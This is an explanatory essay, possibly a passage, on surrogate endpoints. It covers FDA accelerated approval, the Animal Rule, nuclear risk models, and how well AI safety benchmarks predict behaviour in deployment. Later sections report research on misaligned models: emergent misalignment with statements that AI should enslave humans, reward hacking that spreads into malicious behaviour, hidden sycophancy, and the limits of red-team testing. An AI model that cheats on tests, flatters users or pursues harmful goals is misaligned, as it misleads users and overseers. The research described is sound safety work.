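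Other counts are similar. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 15 of 66 cancer uses approved since 2009 because the drugs proved no better than standard care. An earlier study, described in Journal for Clinical Studies, covered 93 cancer approvals from 1992 to May 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival in 19 of them. In 19 cases the company had confirmed the drug on the same surrogate that won it approval. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that outside cancer, too, confirmatory trials and conversions to regular approval between 2013 and 2024 relied heavily on surrogates.

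### Full approval without the second trial

Accelerated approval requires the company to keep studying the drug, but regular approval based on a surrogate does not. In cancer, the regular route is more common. In a study published in JAMA on 30 July 2026, Brian Shkabari and colleagues analysed 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025. According to Al-Faruque's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026), just over a quarter were accelerated. Most were regular approvals that added a new use for an existing drug based on a surrogate.

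The evidence behind cancer approvals also changed over the two decades.

| Share of cancer drug approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint: overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint: progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint: response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Trial had no control group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The last two rows are related. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so researchers can attribute a response to the drug without a control group. They can't do this with survival, because some patients live for years on any treatment. A trial without a control group that reports only response rates can establish that a drug acts on the tumour, but it provides little evidence about whether the drug helps patients live longer.

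Shkabari and colleagues conclude that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little, because regular approval on a surrogate "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials". Their argument depends on how good the surrogates are, since a validated surrogate would make a second trial unnecessary. But the survey of 55 cancer approvals described earlier found high trial-level correlations for the surrogates used in few of the regular approvals.

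In 2025, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 8 of 17 new cancer medicines but to only 1 of 38 new uses for existing ones (FDA, 2026). Companies therefore rarely have to run a confirmatory trial when they extend a cancer drug to new patients. This doesn't prove that standards are lower for new uses, since some of those approvals may rest on survival data.

Recent FDA draft guidance favours measuring outcomes directly. A 2026 draft on evidence of effectiveness states that "use of a clinical endpoint is preferred when feasible" and describes a surrogate as an alternative. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), from a law firm that advises drug companies, suggests this could signal a broader change in the agency's view of accelerated approval. Another draft, from August 2025, recommends that randomised cancer trials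 examine deaths for signs of harm even when survival is not the main endpoint. This would help catch drugs that delay tumour growth but shorten life. Neither draft binds the agency. Its main draft on accelerated approval, from December 2024, was still not final in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

### Four cases

The pathway worked roughly as Congress intended for bevacizumab, although slowly. The drug blocks the growth of blood vessels that supply tumours. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer after a trial in which it lengthened median progression-free survival from about 6 months to about 12. Two further trials found that it lengthened progression-free survival by only about one to three months, and none of the three trials found that patients lived longer. The drug also caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding and, occasionally,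 holes in the bowel.

The FDA moved to withdraw this use in December 2010. Genentech, the manufacturer, contested the decision at a public hearing, and the commissioner made the withdrawal final in November 2011, nearly four years after the approval. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers, where the evidence was better, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. This case also shows that a surprising result on a surrogate can shrink in a repeat trial, whether or not the surrogate predicts survival.

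The dispute over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, was about the surrogate itself. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both early because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial and 2% faster in the other, though the drug had cleared amyloid in both. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers would accept the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked.

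The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. It had not asked the advisers about that surrogate, and three of them resigned. Biogen had until 2030 to report the confirmatory trial. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, largely refused to pay for the drug outside trials. In January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not establish whether aducanumab helps patients.

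Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people and received full approval in July 2023. That result gives some support to amyloid as a surrogate and makes the FDA's 2021 guess look more reasonable. It doesn't show that aducanumab works, because the two drugs bind to different forms of the protein and may differ in their other effects.

The case of tazemetostat shows that a confirmatory trial can uncover harm as well as a lack of benefit. The FDA approved the drug in 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and then for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. Both approvals were based on response rates in trials without a control group. The confirmatory trial in lymphoma, SYMPHONY-1, added tazemetostat or a placebo to two standard drugs. Second blood cancers developed in 18 of the 318 patients who took tazemetostat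 and in none of the control group.

The manufacturer, Ipsen, withdrew the drug in March 2026, and IntuitionLabs dates the formal end of both approvals to 22 June. Strictly, the finding applies to tazemetostat in combination with those two drugs. The original label already warned of second cancers, but cases in a trial without a control group are hard to attribute to the drug, because earlier chemotherapy can also cause them. In *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), FDA accepts that the pathway has a general weakness, because smaller or shorter trials provide less information about rare and delayed side effects.

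The longest-running dispute concerns Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin and gradually lose the ability to walk and breathe. Sarepta Therapeutics sells three drugs that make cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene, letting them produce a shortened version of the protein. The surrogate was the amount of dystrophin in muscle, which rose in treated boys, but on average to less than 2% of the normal level.

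The FDA approved the first of these drugs, Exondys 51, in 2016, although its advisory committee had voted against it and its reviewers had recommended rejecting it. Vyondys 53 followed in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021. Results reported in November 2025 from ESSENCE, the confirmatory trial of the two later drugs, showed that neither significantly improved movement compared with placebo, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

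Sarepta has nevertheless applied for full approval of both drugs. In *Sarepta Announces FDA Acceptance of sNDAs for AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®*, the company acknowledges that ESSENCE missed its main endpoint but points out that dystrophin increased and that the results numerically favoured the drugs. It blames the result partly on the COVID-19 pandemic and on differences in how fast the disease progresses. It also cites studies of ordinary care. In one, boys on Vyondys 53 needed a ventilator at night 7.5 years later than others.

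A missed endpoint doesn't prove that a drug is useless, especially in a disease this rare and slow. But the company made its favourable analyses of ESSENCE after seeing the results, and the other studies were not randomised, so the boys who obtained an expensive drug may also have had better care in general. The higher dystrophin in ESSENCE adds little evidence of benefit, because the trial was meant to test whether more dystrophin led to better movement.

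The FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027. BioSpace quotes analysts who expect the agency to be more lenient after recent departures, including that of Vinay Prasad, the critic of cancer surrogates, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products. Asianet Newsable's *SRPT Stock Climbs After Sarepta Seeks Permanent FDA Nod* reports that Sarepta hasn't applied for full approval of Exondys 51. Ten years after the drug reached the market, its label still makes continued approval conditional on evidence of benefit.

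### Early access and what it costs

The case for accelerated approval is clearest when the drug works, as imatinib did. The FDA approved it for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001 because it normalised patients' blood counts and reduced the number of cancerous cells. Later trials confirmed the benefit, and most patients now live with a disease that used to kill most people who had it within several years. If the FDA had waited for survival data, many patients would have died before they could get the drug.

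Craven (2026), in *Study*, describes interviews with breast cancer patients, who most readily accepted uncertain evidence when they had no other treatment. This roughly matches the legal test, under which the FDA considers whether other treatments are available. Most patients preferred drugs that lengthen life while preserving its quality, and were willing to wait for them.

There is also some evidence from ordinary care that drugs given accelerated approval benefit patients. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who took drugs during the period of accelerated approval with patients on existing treatments, and found better outcomes for most of the drugs studied. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in health or in access to good hospitals. Three of the four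 researchers work for Genentech, which sells drugs approved through the pathway.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, a December 2025 study of Medicare patients, is less favourable. It covers 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. During the early-access period, 178,708 Medicare patients received these drugs. Evidence showed longer survival for 27 of the 90 uses and no such benefit for 30. For the other 33, whether the drugs extended survival was still unknown. Most of the patients received drugs that extended survival little or not at all, and Medicare paid a great deal for each year of life gained.

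How long a failed drug stays on sale largely determines whether early access does more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 patients a year take each new drug, half of the drugs lengthen life by six months and half shorten it by two, and a prompt confirmatory trial takes three years. Approving the drugs before the trial instead of after it gives an expected gain of 3 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 6 = 9,000 months of life per drug. The gain stops growing after three years, because the good drugs would have reached patients by then anyway. The expected loss per drug grows by 1,000 × 0.5 × 2 = 1,000 months for every year that the bad drugs stay on sale, so it cancels the gain after nine years.

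These numbers are invented, but actual delays have been of similar length. For cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017, Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. With the figures above, the longer delay would make early approval harmful overall, while the shorter one would preserve most of the gain. But the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so patients waited longer to learn which drugs worked.

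Companies have as little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial as to pay for validation studies, since they could lose the whole market if the result is bad. *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* adds that companies have charged high prices despite the uncertainty, which makes each year of delay more valuable to them. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023 while the manufacturer contested its withdrawal.

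A delay in confirming a drug's benefit is also a mild warning about the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 cancer uses that entered the pathway between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Drugs with the largest benefits in confirmatory trials tended to convert fastest, and those with little benefit or safety concerns at the outset took longer. The drugs still waiting for results are therefore likely to be worse than average, so the success rate among finished trials probably overstates how well the pathway works.

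The powers the FDA gained in December 2022 let it make a company start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial before approval, when the company has the most reason to comply. Recruitment is also easier then, because patients can't get the drug elsewhere. It's too early to judge the effect on outcomes, as trials that began under the new rules have had little time to finish.

Accelerated approval is defensible despite this record because someone must later measure the true endpoint. The trials of bevacizumab and tazemetostat took years, but patients and doctors eventually learned what the surrogate had not shown. They learned nothing from aducanumab because its confirmatory trial was abandoned, which was a greater failure than acting early. A confirmatory trial that measures another surrogate loses most of its value as a safeguard. For the same reason, the FDA advises against accelerated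 approval when a trial to verify the benefit would be infeasible. No such trial would be feasible for an AI safety score if its true endpoint were a catastrophe.

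## When the true outcome cannot be tested: animal studies and risk models

Accelerated approval depends on a company eventually being able to run a confirmatory trial, which may never be possible for some drugs. Doctors can't infect volunteers with smallpox to see whether an antiviral saves them, and there are no natural cases to study because vaccination eradicated the disease. Since 2002, a US regulation called the Animal Rule has let the FDA approve such drugs based on animal studies.

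### The Animal Rule

FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) sets out the rule and limits it to treatments for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. The rule applies only if exposing volunteers would be unethical, studies after an accident or attack have not been feasible, and the drug can't qualify for approval another way.

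In 2000 the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who have inhaled anthrax, because the drug reached concentrations in human blood that had been associated with better survival in infected animals. Doctors also knew that it cured other bacterial infections in people. The agency didn't need an animal rule for this approval because blood concentration was a surrogate endpoint measured in humans.

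FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* explains that companies must still test a drug's safety in people. For effectiveness, the rule sets four conditions, shown here with the evidence for tecovirimat, a smallpox drug.

| Condition | Evidence for tecovirimat |
|---|---|
| Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it | The drug blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body |
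| The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in one especially well-studied animal model | It protected macaques from monkeypox virus and rabbits from rabbitpox |
| The endpoint in animals clearly relates to the benefit wanted in people | The animals survived |
| Data from animals and people allow the choice of an effective human dose | Volunteers reached blood concentrations at or above those active in animals |

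The first condition, which requires a mechanism, is unusual because the FDA doesn't generally ask how a drug works when a company has human trials. The agency notes that quinine and the first smallpox vaccine both predate the germ theory of disease. It asks for a mechanism here because that gives some assurance that a result in animals will apply to people. A plausible mechanism is normally the weakest evidence for a surrogate, but the Animal Rule relies on it much more heavily.

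The second condition drew an objection that repeated studies in one species should be enough. The FDA replied that repetition makes an animal result more credible but not more relevant to humans, and that many treatments have worked in animals and then failed in people. It allowed exceptions, for example when a virus infects only one species besides humans.

After approval, the company must also study the drug in people if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical. It must submit a plan for these studies with its application. As with accelerated approval, the drug can lose its approval if a study fails, but nobody can set a completion date for a study that has to wait for an outbreak.

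### Tecovirimat: from macaques to patients

The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018. A dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight for 14 days had kept more than 90% of macaques alive after a normally lethal dose of monkeypox virus. A placebo-controlled trial in 449 healthy adults provided data on safety and blood concentrations. The FDA label states that the drug's effectiveness against smallpox in humans is undetermined.

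Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing mpox, a disease with fever and a painful rash that is usually much milder than smallpox. The FDA considered mpox ineligible for the Animal Rule because trials in patients were ethical and feasible. The European Union's drug regulator, the EMA, judged such trials impossible at the time and accepted the animal data for both mpox and smallpox. Outbreaks then gave researchers enough patients to test the drug.

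The first large trial, PALM007, ran in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from October 2022 to July 2024. Investigators randomly assigned 295 hospital patients to tecovirimat and 302 to a placebo. *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the skin healed after a median of 7 days on the drug and 8 on placebo. The hazard ratio for healing was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31). A ratio above 1 favours the drug because the event measured is recovery, but chance could explain this result.

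The STOMP trial tested tecovirimat against the milder form of mpox that spread around the world in 2022. It randomly assigned 412 adults in seven countries to tecovirimat or placebo in a two-to-one ratio. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by day 29 the disease had resolved in 83% of the tecovirimat group and 84% of the placebo group. The drug didn't reduce severe pain either. CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* reports that by day 15 viral DNA was undetectable in 82% of patients on the drug and 80% on placebo.

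*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two more randomised trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, found no benefit from tecovirimat. In March 2026 the EMA recommended ending the drug's use for mpox but left the smallpox approval in place.

### Why mpox is an indirect test

The macaque studies behind the approval measured survival, while the mpox trials measured healing. In PALM007, five patients died in each group (1.7% overall), far too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths. A trial would need about 5,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in that rate.

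Patients also started treatment later than most of the animals had. In one set of primate studies that the EMA cites, 83% of animals survived when treatment began 4 days after infection, 50% survived when it began at 6 days, and none survived without treatment. Participants entered PALM007 a median of 6 days after their first symptoms and STOMP a median of 8 days after, and they had been infected even earlier.

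*Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* (Rössler, Aid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the delay mattered by infecting 32 macaques and randomly assigning them to four groups of eight. Three groups started tecovirimat on days 2, 5 and 9 respectively, and the fourth went untreated. With treatment from day 2, only two of the eight animals developed lesions that progressed beyond flat spots. Treatment from day 5, when lesions were just appearing, still reduced their number. Treatment from day 9, when virus levels had peaked, had almost no effect.

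Even early treatment didn't make lesions heal sooner, so healing time may be a poor measure of whether an antiviral works. SIGA Technologies, which makes tecovirimat, paid for the experiment, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. But the amount of virus in the blood followed the same pattern and is harder for an observer to bias.

The patient data neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. In PALM007 the hazard ratio for healing was 1.16 among patients treated within a week of their first symptoms and 1.00 among the rest, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Low drug levels are a less likely explanation. About 35% of patients had concentrations below the minimum effective level at some point between doses, but those with higher concentrations didn't heal faster.

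The EMA kept the smallpox approval because the course of the disease and the likely use of the drug differ from those in mpox. Timothy Wilkin, the senior investigator of STOMP, thought the results of PALM007 "inject a note of caution" into approvals under the Animal Rule. He is right that the failures matter, because a success in mpox would have raised confidence in the smallpox drug. Four failures should therefore lower that confidence, though not by much if late treatment caused them. In that case, the drug would also be useful to fewer people. Those who knew they had been exposed to smallpox could take it in time, but those who reached hospital with a full rash might not benefit.

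### Core damage frequency: a surrogate built from a model

Nuclear regulators also need evidence about accidents too rare to count. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Nobody can measure such small increases, so the NRC uses core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor will have an accident that severely damages its fuel. The benchmark is one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

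To estimate this frequency, engineers list events that could start an accident and draw a fault tree for each safety system, showing which combinations of broken parts and human errors would make it fail. The failure rates come from records of many plants. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity three times a century, each of its two backup generators fails once in 100 attempts, and operators fail to restore power in time one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the core damage frequency from this cause is 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 3 in 10 million per year. But if a flood or shared defect also disables both generators once in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is about 11 times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators.

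A second calculation connects core damage to deaths. In *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007), NRC staff estimated that if the containment building failed in a severe accident, the average person within ten miles would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of a resulting cancer. Multiplying this by a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year gives a yearly risk of 4 in 10 million, below the limit of 2 in a million that the NRC derives from its cancer goal.

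The NRC also reviews precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only its thin inner lining. NRC analysts estimated that this and other faults at the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage within a year. Such reviews can reveal faults that the original analysis left out, but they aren't an independent check, because analysts use much the same fault trees to calculate how close each event came to core damage.

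Operating experience is also too limited to settle the matter. US power reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years with one major core accident in a large commercial plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. That record is compatible with a true frequency from about one in 180,000 reactor-years to one in 800. The containment held at Three Mile Island, and studies have found no clear evidence of deaths from the radiation, so no US accident has tested the predicted number of deaths. The goals also leave out deaths from evacuation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, while radiation has caused few, if any.

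AI developers have no comparable failure data. Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate from many similar pumps doing the same job, but nobody has failure rates for the individual parts of a language model. But researchers can create a flawed model and experiment on it.

### Model organisms of AI flaws

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse, that scientists study to learn about other species. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, proposed an AI equivalent. Researchers would train models to be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and then study the flaw and test remedies. The flawed model corresponds to the infected macaque, and a method for detecting or correcting the flaw corresponds to the drug.

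One much-studied flaw is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a statement that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the apparent intent mattered as well as the code.

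Emergent misalignment partly meets the Animal Rule's condition on mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour. This is a plausible account of how the flaw arises and how to correct it, but it covers only one flaw and may not apply to those with other causes.

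Researchers can easily test several models, but it is harder to show that those models meet the condition on species. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. However, these families have similar designs and learned from similar text, so they may be more like breeds than species. The FDA also wants species that are expected to respond as humans do, and nobody knows which small models respond as the largest ones will.

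The biggest weakness of model organisms is their endpoint. The macaque studies measured survival, which also matters for patients, while researchers usually judge a flawed model by its answers to test questions. A treatment that improves those answers has improved a surrogate that has not yet been linked to harm.

### Do implanted flaws resemble natural ones?

Rössler and colleagues acknowledge that injecting macaques with a large dose of virus produces a faster and more uniform illness than natural infection does. A flaw that researchers implant in a model through narrow training may likewise differ from one that arises on its own in ordinary training.

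*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides direct evidence of such a difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the internal activity of models before and after narrow training. The change in activity revealed the subject of the training even while the models read the first few words of unrelated text. A detection method could therefore succeed on a model organism by picking up traces of the artificial training, which a natural flaw might not leave. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces, so researchers can make more realistic model organisms.

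Results also depend on how researchers implant the flaw. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive flattery, and tested tools for finding them. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples. If a tool's success rate differs between two ways of implanting a flaw, either rate is a poor estimate of how well the tool would detect flaws that arise naturally.

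*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic model organism so far, built at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on real tasks from the company's own training, chosen because they were open to these cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it became more willing to cooperate with malicious requests and to express harmful goals, though nobody had trained it to do either. The result makes it more plausible that ordinary training could produce broad misalignment by accident, although the researchers had supplied the cheats and selected the vulnerable tasks.

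Some natural flaws are already available for comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company had not intended this flaw and had failed to catch it before release. Developers could treat such cases as the FDA treats an outbreak. They could test whether the detection methods and remedies that worked on model organisms also work on the natural flaw, and publish the results even if they don't.

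## Do AI evaluation scores predict behaviour in use?

An evaluation score is the rate at which a model's responses to a set of prompts or tasks receive a particular grade. AdvBench, a widely cited public test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. A tester sends them to a model, a grader (often another language model) marks each reply as harmful or harmless, and the share of harmless replies is the score.

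To find out whether scores have an individual-level association with harm, researchers have to compare models' scores before release with their behaviour afterwards, just as doctors compared people's blood pressure with their later strokes.

### What the scores leave out

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. On such a benchmark, a mildly insulting reply can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers a single message, although real conversations often include many.

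Harm also depends on how many people use a model, so refusals don't measure harm avoided, even when the grader is right about every reply. Yu and colleagues tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Assuming that OpenAI had 59% of the users and Anthropic 3%, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's model could cause about 14 times as much harm as Anthropic's. They call these figures illustrative, since nobody tracked what happened to any teenagers.

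### How much a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful replies to a set of test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculated how much such a result proves.

If a model gives harmful replies at a true rate p, the chance that it gives none in 520 independent prompts is (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. A tester who sees no harmful replies can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n if it hasn't happened in n trials.

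That limit is too high to be reassuring about a rare harm. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 prompts would still pass the test 59.4% of the time. If users then sent it a million similar prompts, it would give about 1,000 harmful replies.

Kaur also asked how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. She compared a riskier model, with harm rate p, to a safer one with half that rate. The clean result is less probable from the riskier model, by a factor of

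((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

and the tester multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by this factor. The table starts from even odds.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Probability that the model is the riskier one, after a pass | Prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 44% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 49% | 13,862 |
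| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | just under 50% | 138,629 |

Kaur assumes that the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts. Even a clean result on a test that size cannot halve the odds of elevated risk if the riskier model's rate of harmful replies is below about 1.4 in 100,000. In a test of 520 prompts, a single harmful reply is stronger evidence than a clean result if the riskier model's rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful reply raises the probability of the riskier model from 50% to 61%, while a clean result lowers it only to 44%.

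Real tests are usually weaker than these figures suggest, because benchmark writers produce many prompts from the same template. If each template yields 25 prompts and the replies to them have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Developers rarely publish enough detail to correct for this. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Academic papers have a similar weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

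The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and its main formula dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few real ones. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can be informative about common harms, but that developers need other evidence about rare ones. If the riskier model causes a harm once in 100 prompts, 458 clean replies reduce the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by a factor of ten, and AdvBench has enough prompts for that.

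Skilled human testers can provide some of it. Suppose a team of experts draws a dangerous answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the probability that a model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. Under Kaur's assumptions, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the probability as much for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team can learn its success rate only by practising on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, which are similar to the model organisms described earlier, but Kaur writes that almost no developers report how often their testers succeed.

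All of these calculations are about the rate on prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two harmful-prompt benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't trying to do harm. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

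### Can benchmarks support regulation at all?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than Kaur in arguing that regulators shouldn't rely on benchmarks at all. It compares AI tests with crash tests. Engineers know which physical factors determine the damage in a crash, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good result on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

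To show how much safety scores depend on wording, one study placed each of 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a large safety benchmark, in 20 slightly different prompts. It tested 11 models, none with more than about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and collected 35,200 replies. Changing a few characters, such as capital letters in the instruction, sometimes turned a refusal into an answer. The safety score varied between wordings by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for one, Mixtral 8x7B.

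This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It shows that a score from a single test wording is unreliable, but it didn't measure how the models behaved in real use. Blood pressure also varies from one reading to the next, so doctors average several readings. An average over all 20 wordings might predict behaviour well or badly, and researchers would need data from real use to find out.

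The demand for a theory is also stricter than medicine's own standard. Doctors had a convincing theory of why suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, and it misled them. The evidence for using disease-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in colon cancer came mainly from 18 trials that measured both. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that benchmarks can't guarantee safety, but a regulator could still use a score that predicts harm imperfectly if someone has measured how accurate it is. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, they propose requiring human oversight and auditing what systems produce in practice. Such audits would supply some of the missing measurements.

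### The same model under different conditions

If a score reflects a stable property of a model, it should change little when testers ask the same questions in another way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When models got the same items as open questions instead of multiple choice, their scores (higher is better) rose by 4.8 percentage points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model graded the open ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the measurement method, not to a change in the models.

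The main study covered six leading models and 60,112 graded responses. It compared plain models with models inside a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. Companies usually test the plain model but often sell it inside a scaffold. Two common scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. A third, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so this scaffold changed the questions as well as the system being tested.

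The averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. A buyer who compared the two models' scores without the scaffold could therefore pick the one that does worse with it.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would distinguish safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The study therefore can't show whether a combined score is nearly useless or very good, which is a reason not to base a release decision on one. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was also one of the models tested, so Gringras asks for an independent replication.

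### Scores compared with real use

In a more direct comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used an automated grader to measure how often each model misbehaved in these conversations, then checked whether OpenAI's safety tests had predicted the changes from one model to the next.

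The test was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 16 of them, the test correctly predicted whether the real rate of forbidden content would rise or fall. It was right in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

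These six comparisons show how the test could succeed or fail.

| Change of model | Content | Failures on the test | Cases per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
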